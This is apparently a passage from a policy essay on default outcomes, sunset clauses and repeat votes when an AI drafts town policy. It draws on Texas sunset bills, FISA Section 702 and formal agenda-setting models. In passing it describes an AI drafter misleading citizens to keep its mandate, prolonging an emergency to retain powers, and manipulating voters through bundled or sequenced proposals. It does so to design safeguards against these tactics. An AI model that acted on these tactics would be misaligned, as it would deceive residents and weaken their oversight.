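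The House passed its own versions of both, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Lege Lines* (2017). But according to the law firm Foley & Lardner, Patrick let the sunset bills die once it was clear that the Senate's versions would fail in the House. Governor Greg Abbott then had to call a special session, in which legislators may consider only subjects that the governor chooses. Besides the sunset bills, he added 19 subjects, including property taxes and the bathroom bill (Wilson, 2017).

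Patrick had won his two bills a second chance, but little else. The Senate moved the renewals first, as separate bills, and the House passed them unanimously on 11 August (Associated Press, 2017). Abbott signed them within hours. After that, nobody could threaten to close the Medical Board. The two chambers adjourned four days later without agreeing on property taxes (TCCE, 2021). The bathroom bill did not become law either.

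Romer and Rosenthal worried that agencies would use the threat of expiry to get larger budgets. In Texas, the threat helped someone who did not run the agencies and had no quarrel with them. Anyone who can block a renewal, including a town official who decides what goes on the ballot, can demand something in return. Voters may also struggle to tell whom to blame. One Republican state senator said that the House had created the crisis and that its proposed fix would have saved the five agencies without extending the chapters of state law that also needed renewal.

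### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each person. The agencies also pick up messages between these foreigners and Americans, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. Whenever the law has come up for renewal, members of both parties have tried to add a warrant requirement. In 2024 an amendment to do this failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

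In 2026, leaders of the Republican majority controlled which texts the House could vote on. According to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026), in April they used a procedure that barred amendments, so members could not vote on requiring warrants. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supports such a requirement, blamed the whole impasse on the leaders' refusal to allow votes on reforms.

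Members therefore faced something close to an approve-or-reject vote. In one night they rejected both a five-year renewal with limited reforms and an 18-month renewal with none. Congress passed a 10-day extension instead. At the end of April it added another 45 days, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports. The House also passed a three-year renewal with new limits on FBI searches but no warrant requirement, which its leaders combined with a ban on a central bank digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

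A compromise to renew Section 702 looked possible until President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking Trump's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats then refused to renew the law, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). A last short extension failed in the House on 11 June, and the law expired the next day.

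Surveillance continued after the law expired because a special court, which reviews the programme each year, had already approved another year of collection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders in force when the law ends remain valid until their own expiry dates. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that favours reform, dates the approval to 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. After that, agencies will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

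The default was therefore mild for nine months and will then become much stricter. The mild period probably made it easier for members to hold out for better terms, though anger over Pulte might have defeated the renewal anyway. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal because he feared companies might stop cooperating.

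Who drafts the renewal may matter more than the deadline. Democrats will control Congress from January, and Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the programme, expects that a renewal of Section 702 passed next year would be "a very different 702". Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that a Republican senator, Mike Rounds, wants to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before January. Members who would rather let Section 702 expire than renew it without a warrant requirement would then have to vote against the defence bill too. The default outcome of a rejection would no longer be just the expiry of Section 702, which many members can accept, but also the loss of the defence bill, which few can.

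More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November, and Section 702 remained expired in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

### What should expire under an AI drafter

A town that lets an AI write policy could set an expiry date for each policy, for the AI's right to draft, or for any emergency powers it gives the AI. These dates lead to different defaults, even if they look alike in the town's rules.

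| What expires | What the town has if nobody renews it | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bus policy | No bus service | The drafter can ask a high price for renewal |
| The AI's mandate to draft | The present bus service, with someone else drafting changes | Old policies age and keep any slant they had |
| Emergency powers | The ordinary rules | The emergency may continue, or seem to |

Suppose the AI has moved bus spending to 120 and its mandate lasts four years. If voters do not renew it, spending stays at 120 and the elected council takes over the drafting. The decisive voter can now remove the AI as drafter without losing her bus service. If she expects the AI to raise spending to 128 at the next vote and the council to cut it to 105, she will choose the council.

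An AI that aimed to keep its position would have a reason to stay closer to what citizens want. In Callander and Martin's model of rival parties, the risk of losing power similarly keeps policy near the middle. But the same aim would give the AI a reason to mislead citizens before the renewal vote. It might be safer to train the AI to be indifferent to keeping its position. Citizens could still replace it under the mandate, but the prospect of replacement would not make it more careful.

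Section 702 is a partial precedent because the government lost the power to get new yearly approvals while the existing one continued. But it covers only a year, and a town would want its policies to last until voters replaced them. The Swiss government could not lose its taxing power without losing most of its money, and a town should avoid that situation. A mandate can expire safely only if the town can pay for and run its services without the AI.

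The town must also be able to write policy without the AI. If it has dismissed its planners and no one else can draft a transport code, nobody can update its policies after the mandate ends. With a quality loss of 100 a year, a policy at 120 would after four years be as bad for the decisive voter as a well-maintained policy at 128, so she would have gained nothing by dismissing the AI. The AI could no longer threaten her with an immediate end to the buses, but she would depend on it more each year. Keeping a second drafter ready would cost money even in years when nobody used it.

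When the AI's mandate expires, the policies it has already passed stay in force. If the new drafter would also set spending high, it can keep the old budget of 120 by proposing nothing lower. The town could let citizens petition for a vote on an inherited policy, or have an independent body review inherited policies after each change of drafter.

An AI that expects to lose its mandate also has no reason to limit what it proposes in its final months. A town could allow only urgent repairs to go to a vote then, though someone other than the AI would have to decide what counts as urgent. The AI should not write the question that renews its own mandate either, because it could ask for a longer term or wider powers, as the Swiss Federal Council did when it first sought an unlimited term. The founding rules could fix the question and the date, and require a separate vote on it so that nobody could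 use the renewal the way Patrick used the Medical Board's.

A strict expiry date suits emergency powers better than ordinary policies. Suppose a flood hits the town and the council lets the AI close roads and reroute buses for 30 days without a vote. On day 31, the normal timetable returns. A default of zero means no extra powers, which is what most residents will want once the flood is over.

If the streets are still flooded on day 30, however, residents may accept much broader powers to avoid being left with a timetable that buses can't follow. An AI that also ran the pumps could gain by draining the streets slowly, so someone else should decide whether the emergency has ended. A renewal should cover only the powers that the council first granted. The AI's orders under those powers also need end dates, or a road it closed for the flood could stay closed long after its power to close roads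 had expired.

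## Drafters who may propose again after a rejection

A drafter that loses a vote can often try again, as Oregon's school boards did. When a vote concerns a single number and everyone's preferences are known, extra votes don't help the drafter. In the running example, where the decisive voter wants 100 and the drafter wants 170, a default of 80 lets the drafter pass 120. Once 120 passes, the decisive voter will reject anything higher. If she rejects 120 hoping for a better offer, the drafter can propose it again at the last vote, when she has nothing to gain by refusing. The result is 120 however many votes the town holds, as long as the service does not deteriorate between votes. Repeated votes matter much more when a draft covers several questions.

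### Four bus plans and three votes

A drafter that can adjust each proposal to the result of the last vote may get exactly what it wants, however good the default is. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) prove that this can happen even when voters foresee every later proposal and the drafter cannot commit in advance to what it will propose. The paper is an earlier version of their 2023 article on legislatures.

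Their example has four policies, which could be bus plans for a town with three neighbourhoods of equal size, each of which votes as a bloc. Plan Z is the present network and the default.

| | Likes best | Second | Third | Likes least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafter | W | X | Y | Z |
| North | Z | W | X | Y |
| Centre | X | Y | Z | W |
| South | Y | Z | W | X |

If the town holds three votes, it ends up with W, even though all three neighbourhoods prefer Z. The winner of each vote becomes the default for the next, and the winner of the third takes effect.

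The explanation starts with the last vote. If Z is still the default, the drafter cannot pass W or X, because a majority prefers Z to each of them, so it proposes Y, and Centre and South approve. If the default is Y, it proposes X and wins the votes of North and Centre. If the default is X, it proposes W and wins the votes of North and South.

Everyone can predict this at the second vote. Suppose Z is still the default and the drafter proposes Y. A no vote leads to Y in the end, while a yes vote makes Y the default and leads to X. North and Centre prefer X to Y, so they vote yes. If Y is already the default, the drafter proposes X. A no vote leads to X and a yes vote leads to W, so North and South vote yes.

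At the first vote, the drafter proposes Y. Approving it leads to W and rejecting it leads to X. North and South prefer W to X, so they approve, even though North is voting to replace its favourite plan with the one it likes least.

| Default | Final plan with one vote left | With two votes left | With three votes left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |
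| W | W | W | W |

North and South could keep Z by voting no three times, and both would prefer that to W. But at the last vote South would rather have Y, and would join Centre to pass it. North knows this, so it has no reason to keep its side of the bargain. The drafter has power because a different majority is available for each step.

The result is the same if an approved plan is final and the drafter may return only after a rejection. The drafter then proposes W at the first vote, and North and South approve it because they expect a rejection to lead to X. An observer would see a clear majority approve W in a single vote, even though everybody likes W less than the old plan.

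Ali and colleagues call a problem "manipulable" if, for every policy except the drafter's favourite, there is another policy that both the drafter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. If the problem is manipulable, the list of policies is finite and nobody's ranking has ties, then one fewer round of voting than there are policies is enough to guarantee the drafter its favourite from any default. If the problem is not manipulable, there is at least one default from which the drafter cannot get its favourite, however many rounds there are.

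A drafter can do this without a long-range plan. At each vote, it can propose the policy it ranks highest among those that a majority prefers to the current default. Training an AI system not to pursue multi-step plans therefore might not prevent the problem.

The model assumes that the drafter knows every voter's ranking and that voters reason perfectly. Evidence from human legislatures suggests that drafters are powerful but don't fully control the outcome. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence. Diermeier and Fong (2008), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, cite laboratory experiments and a study of congressional transport projects in which proposers had an advantage, but a much smaller one than a standard bargaining model predicted. None of this research tested the three-vote result.

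### Why bundling helps the drafter

When people judge policies by their distance from an ideal, whether a problem is manipulable depends mainly on how many separate questions it contains. With one question, the drafter cannot improve on any policy between its own ideal and the decisive voter's. With two, the problem is never manipulable if the drafter's ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals span. With three or more, the problem is almost always manipulable, even if voters nearly agree with each other and the drafter wants something very different.

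Suppose bus spending is stuck at 120 and the drafter still wants 170. Its next draft also covers parking charges and library hours, which are already where the drafter wants them, and changes them slightly in a way that a majority would like. A change of 2 units increases the drafter's distance from its overall ideal only from 50 to √(50² + 2²), or about 50.04. The drafter can more than make up for this by also raising bus spending by 0.1, which is too little to put off the residents who gain from the change.

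With three questions, the drafter can almost always find a trade like this, and it can look for a new majority each time. Eventually it also reverses its concessions on parking and libraries. Ali and colleagues point out that a drafter can therefore gain by adding even a "settled" issue to a dispute.

Such small steps could take many rounds of voting, but the drafter can move much faster by combining policies with grants and charges for particular residents. Any problem then becomes manipulable under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto. With n voters and q yes votes required, the drafter needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, because in each round it can do without the support of n − q voters and take what they have. In a town with 101 voters, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule, and five are enough if 76 yes votes are required. In one version of the model,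 the drafter gets all the public projects it wants and voters pay the whole cost.

A single-subject rule, which limits each draft to one subject, could prevent these trades. If every vote concerned only bus spending, the drafter in the running example could not get past 120. But a transport code that sets fares, routes and hours has one subject in the ordinary sense and at least three dimensions in the model. To prevent the trades reliably, the rule would have to require a separate vote on each number and ban grants to particular neighbourhoods. That would also block useful compromises. Residents might accept higher fares in return for later buses but reject either change on its own.

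### A known last vote

In these models, citizens do better when the drafter can reopen a question indefinitely than when everyone knows which vote is the last.

Diermeier and Fong give an example in which three people divide $6 by majority vote. One of them is the drafter, and all three vote. The default gives the drafter $1, the second person $2 and the third $3. If there is only one vote, the drafter takes the third person's money and proposes $4, $2 and nothing. The second person is no worse off and votes yes. (Diermeier and Fong assume that people approve a proposal unless it makes them worse off.)

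If everyone knows that there are exactly two votes, the drafter gets all $6 by the same reasoning. After the first vote, the third person has nothing left to lose and will help the drafter take the second person's $2. She has no reason to block the first proposal, because the drafter would take her money at the last vote anyway.

Now suppose that the drafter can probably return after every vote, with no known end. The second person realises that once the third has nothing, she will have lost a future ally and will be next. She therefore rejects any proposal that leaves the third person with less than $2. The third person protects her for the same reason, so they end up with $2 each, even though both are selfish.

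This protection is not guaranteed, because Diermeier and Fong also find equilibria in which the drafter varies its allies at random and eventually takes almost everything. These equilibria disappear if the legislature must first vote on whether to discuss a policy, which suggests that a town should let citizens decide whether to reopen a question.

In the example of the four bus plans, a drafter that can keep reopening approved plans until it stops or loses a vote gets only Y. The voters refuse to replace Y with X because they know X would lead to W, which a majority likes less than Y. Ali and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of policies, a drafter never does worse with a larger fixed number of votes, and never does better with unlimited votes than with one. A town that tried to restrain its drafter by allowing three votes on each plan could therefore do worse than if it allowed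 one vote or set no limit.

Holding one vote a year with no final year is close to the endless case. It also gives residents time to see how a policy works before the drafter can change it. But if several votes concern the same year's policy, the start of that year is a deadline, and the danger returns. When the drafter can use grants, the danger exists even if everyone learns the date only three votes in advance. The drafter can also create a deadline, for instance by tying its bus plan to a contract that is about to expire.

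If the AI's mandate expires, there is also a last vote on its proposals. Banning new proposals in the mandate's final months would only make that vote earlier. A better protection is to let the next drafter reopen any of the AI's policies that passed, so that the result of the last vote can still be changed.

### Asking for less today

An approved policy becomes the default for the next vote, so a drafter may hold back now to keep voters dissatisfied. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2016), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, study two votes separated by an election that may replace the drafter, the decisive voter or both.

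Suppose the default is 80 and a new housing estate will raise the decisive voter's ideal from 100 to 130 next year. If the drafter passes 120 now, next year's voter will accept at most 140. If it passes only 90, next year's voter will be dissatisfied enough to accept 170. A drafter that cares mainly about the later policy will therefore propose 90 now. If next year's voter will instead want only 70, the drafter should take 120 now, because it won't be able to pass anything higher later.

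A modest draft is therefore weak evidence that its drafter has modest aims. Buisseret and Bernhardt give the example of a 1969 plan to reform Britain's House of Lords. Left-wing Labour members who wanted to abolish the chamber helped defeat the plan, partly because they feared that a reformed chamber would last longer.

Voters who look ahead can also do worse than voters who don't. Suppose that both years matter equally to everyone, and that dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance. If this year's voter ignores the future, the drafter passes 120 now and 140 next year, and the voter's total dissatisfaction is 400 + 1,600, or 2,000. If she looks ahead, she sees that rejecting a draft would mean 80 now and 170 next year, for a total of 5,300. She will accept up to about 151 now to avoid that. The drafter proposes 151, which then stays in force, and the voter's total is about 5,200.

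Foresight hurts her in this example because the drafter can propose again so soon, but it can help her in other cases, such as when next year's drafter and decisive voter are both likely to pull policy the other way. A rule that kept the result of each vote, yes or no, in force for several years would make her less willing to concede, but it would also delay repairs to a failing policy.

### Learning from a rejection

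A drafter that does not know what voters want can learn from a rejection. Voters know this and may reject a draft they like to get a better one. Evdokimov shows that the chance to revise a proposal can therefore help or hurt the drafter.

The table applies Evdokimov's formulas to three cases in which a single decisive voter knows her ideal level of spending and faces a default of 0. The drafter wants to spend as much as possible but is not sure whether her ideal is 100 or something lower. The last column gives the most the drafter can expect if it lowers its request after each rejection and neither side minds waiting.

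| Her ideal if it is not 100 | Chance that it is 100 | Average spending with one vote | Average spending with revised drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 80% | 160 | 120 |
| 30 | 80% | 160 | 124 |
| 30 | 40% | 80 | 92 |

In the top row, a drafter that can hold only one vote proposes 200, which passes four times in five. If it can propose again after a rejection, a voter who wants 100 rejects 200 because she expects the next draft to be 120, which she much prefers. The drafter would gain if it could convince voters that it would never propose again, but nobody would believe it.

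If the voter's ideal might be as low as 30, the drafter's later offer will be 60. A voter whose ideal is 100 would then get 40 less than she wants, so she will accept up to 140 to avoid that offer. Being able to revise helps the drafter if it thinks a high ideal is fairly unlikely, since it no longer has to choose between a large request that will probably fail and a small one that is sure to pass.

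A drafter can also start low and ask for more after a rejection. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) calls this "leapfrogging". Suppose the drafter's ideal is 170 again, and there is an 80 percent chance that the voter's ideal is 100 and a 20 percent chance that it is 60. The drafter first proposes about 30. A voter who wants 60 accepts because she expects the next draft to be 170, which she would reject. A voter who wants 100 finds 30 and 170 about equally bad, so she is willing to reject 30. The drafter then knows that her ideal is 100 and insists on 170, which she accepts because she prefers it to the default of 0.

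Average spending is about 142 if the drafter raises its requests over time and no more than 120 if it lowers them. It would be 136 if the drafter had a single vote and asked for 170. Both rising and falling requests are possible in the model, and which pattern occurs depends on what each side expects of the other.

In extra votes, Oregon did not let a school board ask for more than voters had last rejected, a rule that would prevent leapfrogging. A similar rule for every repeat vote should hold the drafter in this example to about 120, though nobody seems to have tested this.

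A large electorate may find it harder than a single voter to reject a draft strategically. In Evdokimov's full model, voters have private information about a shared question, such as how much the town needs buses. If at least two yes votes are required and voters are equally well informed, the drafter can do as well as if it knew the answer. Voters might all gain if they rejected a large request together, but each expects the others to approve it, so a lone no vote would only cause delay.

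Requiring more yes votes can make this worse. Suppose one voter is much better informed than the others and knows that her ideal is 100. If the drafter's fallback offer under simple majority is 80, she will accept a current proposal of up to 120. A stricter rule might force the drafter to lower its fallback offer to 60 to satisfy more reluctant voters. She likes 60 less than 80, so she will accept a current proposal of up to 140.

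### Limits for a drafter that never tires

A school board needs weeks to write a new budget, which limits how often it can ask voters again even if the law sets no limit. An AI system can write another draft within minutes of a defeat, so a town would have to limit repeat proposals in its rules. This is an inference from how little time and effort AI drafting takes, not a finding about any town that has tried it.

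In Ali and colleagues' model, the number of votes before a deadline is the time available divided by the time each vote takes. If drafting and campaigning take six months, a town can hold two votes in a year on next year's buses. If an AI redrafts overnight and residents vote by phone every week, the town can hold 52.

A limit on resubmission should cover a draft's subject rather than its text, because an AI could easily reword a rejected draft enough for it to count as new. The limit should also cover changes to approved policies, because the drafter in the four-plan example needs all three votes but could win them without ever having a draft rejected.

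The best limit on repeat proposals depends on what is being voted on. For a package with many parts, allowing one vote a year prevents the drafter from moving from one majority to another before the policy takes effect. For a single number, a strict limit can hurt voters when the drafter does not know what they want, because it makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand believable. In that case, voters would usually do better if the drafter could return with a lower request.

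Requiring the AI to publish its whole series of proposals in advance is less reliable. In the four-plan example, this would limit the drafter to X instead of W. But Ali and colleagues give another example, with different preferences, in which the drafter gets X if it can choose each proposal as it goes and W if it must follow a published list. The list commits it to proposing Y if voters reject W, and most voters like Y even less than W. Without the list, they could reject W and count on the drafter to offer X.

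## Default rules for an AI drafter compared

Even if a town limits how many proposals its AI drafter can make, something must take effect when citizens reject one. The table compares six possible rules using the running example, in which the decisive voter wants spending of 100 and the drafter wants 170. It assumes that the last approved policy set spending at 100. The numbers are illustrative.

| Rule | What a rejection leaves | What takes effect |
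| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy ends | No service | 170 |
| The last policy continues without upkeep | 100, with a quality loss of 400 | 120 |
| The last policy continues with upkeep | 100 | 100 |
| An independent body or a citizens' panel chooses | 100 on average, with a variance of 225 | 115 |
| Citizens fix a fallback in advance | 90, if they guess slightly low | 110 |
| The draft takes effect unless citizens reject it | 100, if enough people object | 100 to 170 |

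### Who controls each default

If the existing policy ends on a set date unless citizens approve a new draft, the law that created the policy sets the default. The drafter doesn't need to make this default worse because it can wait for the date to approach. This is dangerous in an emergency because, for example, a bus contract can expire during a flood. The rule favours the drafter and residents who would rather have no service than an expensive one.

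If the existing policy continues after a rejection, an earlier vote determines its position, and whoever controls repairs determines its quality and can make it worse. This rule favours people who are content with the existing policy, whether or not it is maintained. The rule fails when an emergency makes that policy impossible, such as the collapse of a bridge that most bus routes cross.

A panel that chooses the default handles emergencies better, because it can consider events such as a bridge collapse before it decides. But whoever appoints or briefs the panel can influence its choice, and the arrangement favours residents whose views resemble those of the panel's members.

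Announcing the panel's choice before the vote doesn't help voters if the panel is equally likely to choose 85 or 115. If it announces 85, the drafter can pass 115. If it announces 115, no draft that the drafter prefers can pass, so 115 stands. Either way the town gets 115, as it did when nobody knew the panel's choice. To do better, the town needs a panel that lands closer to 100. Averaging the choices of four panels that make independent mistakes would cut the variance from 225 to about 56, and the drafter could then pass 107.5.

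When citizens fix the fallback in advance, the drafter cannot change it later, but the citizens might guess wrong. If the decisive voter wants 100, a fallback of 90 lets the drafter pass 110, and a fallback of 110 would stand, so a mistake of 10 in either direction leaves the outcome 10 above what that voter wants. The rule favours people who want what the town wanted when it chose the fallback. Citizens can also write an emergency fallback, but only for emergencies they foresee.

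### What a failure to agree leaves behind

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf compared default conditions in 1988, when he tried to explain why West Germany's federal programmes and the European Community kept policies that worked badly. Both usually needed all or nearly all their member governments to agree. Scharpf pointed out that a common defence of this requirement, that nobody will agree to become worse off, depends on what happens if the members don't agree.

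If governments fail to agree before joining a union, each remains free to make its own policy. Once they have joined and cannot easily leave, the union's existing policies stay in force when they fail to agree, even if those policies no longer fit. If the union has taken over a subject but has no policy on it, a failure to agree can mean that nobody is able to act.

Keeping an old policy can be expensive, as West Germany's aid to poor regions shows. Unemployment rose sharply in some old industrial regions after 1974, but these regions had been too prosperous to qualify for aid. The regions that already received aid would not give up their share, so the federal government had to find extra money for the new cases. A town that decides by majority can change a policy more easily than governments that need unanimous agreement. But if only an AI may draft policies, it can in effect veto a change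 by refusing to propose it.

Scharpf's comparison suggests another possible default, which returns power to smaller groups after a rejection. Each neighbourhood could take its share of the bus budget and run its own minibuses until the town approved a new plan. This would keep some buses running without giving the drafter control of them. But it would work badly for a flood barrier, which no neighbourhood can build alone, and would favour neighbourhoods where a small network can serve many people.

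### When silence counts as assent

Under some rules, a proposal takes effect unless enough people object. The US Congress used such a rule in August 2011, when the federal government had almost reached its legal borrowing limit. The Budget Control Act let President Obama raise the limit in stages. According to Budget Counsel's *BCA 2011 (Contents)*, the limit rose by $400 billion as soon as he asked, and another $500 billion would follow unless Congress disapproved. A further $1.2 trillion was available later on similar terms.

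The House of Representatives voted 232 to 186 to disapprove the $500 billion increase, as Budget Counsel also records, but the Senate had already rejected its own disapproval measure by 52 to 45, and the increase went ahead. The House objected to the $1.2 trillion increase in January 2012, but that also took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit Since 2011* (2017). The Senate had voted 52 to 44 against considering the House's objection, according to LegiScan's *US HJR98* (2012). Congress used a similar procedure for a suspension of the limit in October 2013, and an objection failed again when the Senate voted 54 to 45 against considering it, according to LegiScan's *US SJR26* (2013).

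The president could have vetoed even an objection that passed both chambers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* therefore concluded that stopping an increase would probably take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Under normal lawmaking procedure, the House alone could have blocked both increases in 2011 and 2012. But some members may have felt free to object because they knew the government could borrow anyway.

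The European Union has a similar rule for countries that break its limits on deficits and debt. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends a sanction to the Council, where national governments vote. Until reforms in late 2011, a sanction needed the support of a qualified majority, a weighted majority well above half. Many sanctions now take effect unless a qualified majority votes against them.

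Seng and Biesenbender (2012) found that countries routinely broke the limits between 1999 and 2010, yet the EU never enforced a true sanction. Seng and Biesenbender expected the new voting rule to make enforcement more effective. Seikel (2016) argues that it also shifts power from national governments to the Commission. There seems to be no published count of how often governments have objected under the new rule or succeeded, so we cannot compare its record with the American one.

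The new rule did not lead to general compliance. Tordoir, van Dijk and Ziesemer write in *Five proposals for enforceable EU fiscal rules* (2023) that countries barely comply, and that technical bodies cannot enforce the rules without support from national governments. A proposer may have good political reasons not to use a power that others would struggle to block. An AI drafter that does not risk offending governments might use such a power more freely, though this is conjecture.

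In a town, the outcome depends heavily on how the rule treats people who do nothing. Suppose residents' preferred policies are spread evenly from 50 to 150, the default is 100, and a draft takes effect unless more than half of all residents object.

| Share of opponents who object | Highest draft that takes effect |
| --- | --- |
| All | 100 |
| 80% | 125 |
| 60% | About 167 |
| Half or fewer | 170 |

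When 60 percent of residents respond, a draft fails only if more than five sixths of all residents dislike it. The drafter can gain by publishing drafts during holidays, or by publishing so many that people stop reading them. Organised groups gain too, because they can gather objections quickly.

People may also stop paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who get too many requests from AI systems start approving them without scrutiny. Microsoft proposes sending only important or uncertain actions to a human reviewer. A town could similarly vote on major changes and let minor ones pass unless someone objects, but the AI drafter should not decide which changes are minor.

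Letting an AI's decision stand unless someone objects can work well when both sides share an aim. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, ran a field experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese vending machine company, where an AI decided how to stock the machines. Workers who could override it freely cut inventory by 1.95 percent but reduced sales by 1.19 percent. Workers who could lower the AI's figure for at most two products per machine cut inventory by 1.28 percent without hurting sales, because they chose their overrides more carefully.

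The company could judge the overrides by stock and sales, but residents who object to a bus plan may want something different from the drafter. Limiting their objections would let the drafter overrule them more often. It is better to treat silence as assent for small, reversible repairs, so the town can start them without waiting for a vote.

In *Programmable Participatory Governance*, Montenegro (2026) proposes a different kind of objection, meant for digital democracy in general rather than for AI drafters. Citizens vote on a proposal before it takes effect and can still trigger a veto afterwards. The veto did not destabilise the system in Montenegro's simulations. A town that adopted this veto would still have to specify which policy applies while people reconsider the vetoed one.

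### A policy to go back to

Continuing the last policy with upkeep gives the best result in the first table because the last policy set spending at 100. If the drafter had already moved spending to 120, the same rule would preserve 120. The decisive voter could block any further increase, but she couldn't undo the increase she had already conceded, because the drafter would never propose a cut.

A reference policy could solve this. It is an older policy that citizens chose freely from rival texts on the ballot, and the town keeps it as the default no matter how many later drafts pass. For a budget, each resident could write down the amount she wants, and the town could take the median. Exaggerating wouldn't help a resident who cares only about this number. If she wants 120 and the median is 100, writing 200 leaves the median at 100, because 120 was already above it.

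The town needs a sunset clause that replaces the current policy with the reference policy unless voters renew the current one. Otherwise, the drafter could protect spending of 120 by never holding a vote.

If the town went back to the old timetable, drivers and passengers would have to adjust, and the timetable may no longer fit the town. If the reference policy sets spending at 100 and these problems amount to a quality loss of 100, the drafter can renew spending at no more than 110. If the quality loss is 400, it can keep spending at 120. In this example, a reference policy therefore restrains the drafter better than continuing the last policy does if the quality loss is below 400. If the drafter had already reached 150, the reference policy would be better for the decisive voter up to a quality loss of 2,500.

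It also prevents concessions from accumulating. In the earlier ratchet example, spending rose at every vote because each approved draft became the next default. If the default at every vote had instead been a reference policy at 100 with a quality loss of 400, the drafter would have got spending of 120 each time.

### When the old policy cannot continue

Suppose a flood destroys the bus depot and the buses in it. The last policy and the reference policy both require those buses, so keeping either legally in force would leave people with no service. If that is as bad for the decisive voter as a quality loss of 4,900, the drafter can get its full 170, just as it could if the policy had expired.

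The town could prepare an emergency service in advance, for example by arranging to borrow buses from neighbouring towns. If this service cost 80 and had a quality loss of 100, she would accept a draft of up to about 122.

The drafter should not decide when an emergency begins or ends. If it could declare one, it could replace a good default with a worse one before an important vote. An inspector could decide instead, subject to a quick appeal in court. The town should also wait until ordinary service returns before it votes on a permanent plan. During the flood, residents might approve almost any plan that got the buses running, and that plan could stay in force for years after the depot reopened.

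### Experiments with AI proposers

There seems to be no published experiment that varies the default to see how an AI proposer responds, and no detailed published proposal for what the default should be when an AI drafts the policy. *Programmable Participatory Governance* concerns human citizens and institutions. In one scenario in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a language model divides $10 between the person it represents and another person, who can accept or reject the split. Rejection always leaves both people with nothing, so the scenario cannot show whether a better default would lead to fairer offers.

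The closest experiment is Fuad Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026). (This is a different Ali from the one behind the models of repeated votes and cherry-picking.) Three copies of one language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, each represented a group and were instructed to get the best result for it. One representative requested a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted on it. Unless all three voted yes, each group received a fallback number of points.

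In one game the fallback was worth 41 points to the proposer's group and 42 to each of the others. The proposer could have offered a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which would have left all three groups better off, but it offered 77, 33 and 71. The second group voted no, and everyone got the fallback.

The setter model predicts that a drafter will propose the plan worth 57, the best plan for itself that can still pass. The AI proposer usually failed to do this even when reminded that it needed three yes votes, and only 6 of its 60 offers passed. When it could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, 31 of 60 passed. The voters made no such mistakes, even though they never saw those counts. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose voted against each of the other 83.

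As a result, 83 of the 120 votes ended in the default outcome. If an AI drafter misjudged a town's voters this often, residents would spend much of their time under the default, so a harsh one would hurt them directly as well as weaken their bargaining position. A stronger model might predict votes much better, which would make rejections rarer but also help it ask for the most that voters would accept. Fuad Ali used AI voters who knew their own payoffs exactly, and did not test whether a better or worse default changed the offers.

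### Does a mild default protect injustice?

A default that preserves the present policy also preserves whatever is unfair about it. Suppose a town has three districts of equal size and its buses have never served the poorest one. If the existing bus network continues after every rejection, the two districts with buses can reject any plan that moves some of their service to the third.

If rejecting the draft ended all bus service, the other two districts would be in a weaker position, but the poorest district would benefit only if the drafter favoured it. This default gives power to the drafter, which needs the votes of only two districts. If it favours the poorest one, it can use the threat of losing all buses to pass a fairer network. If it doesn't, it can restore the old network with the votes of the other two.

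This objection has merit because an AI drafter might be fairer than the town's majority, in which case a mild default would block some good reforms. But without a mild default, the town would have to rely on the drafter staying fair, since residents would have no good way to refuse its policies if it changed.

A mild default also does not protect a minority from the majority. In an earlier experiment by Fuad Ali with a different model, GPT-4.1, proposals needed either a simple majority or a unanimous vote. When the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and each of those 15 left some group below its fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. Unanimity would be unworkable in a town, but a court could enforce a minimum level of service in every district. That minimum should apply to the default as well as to new drafts.

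### Who writes the default rule?

Whoever sets the default can gain much of the power that the rule was supposed to take from the drafter. If the decisive voter's ideal is 100 and an official sets the reference policy at 130, that policy stands. If the official sets it at 70, the drafter can pass 130. The official can therefore move the result 30 away from the voter's ideal by setting the reference policy either too high or too low.

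The median ballot avoids giving this choice to an official, but somebody still has to decide when to hold the ballot and what counts as spending on buses. The town could settle these details before it chooses an AI drafter, when officials are less likely to know which default would help the drafter.

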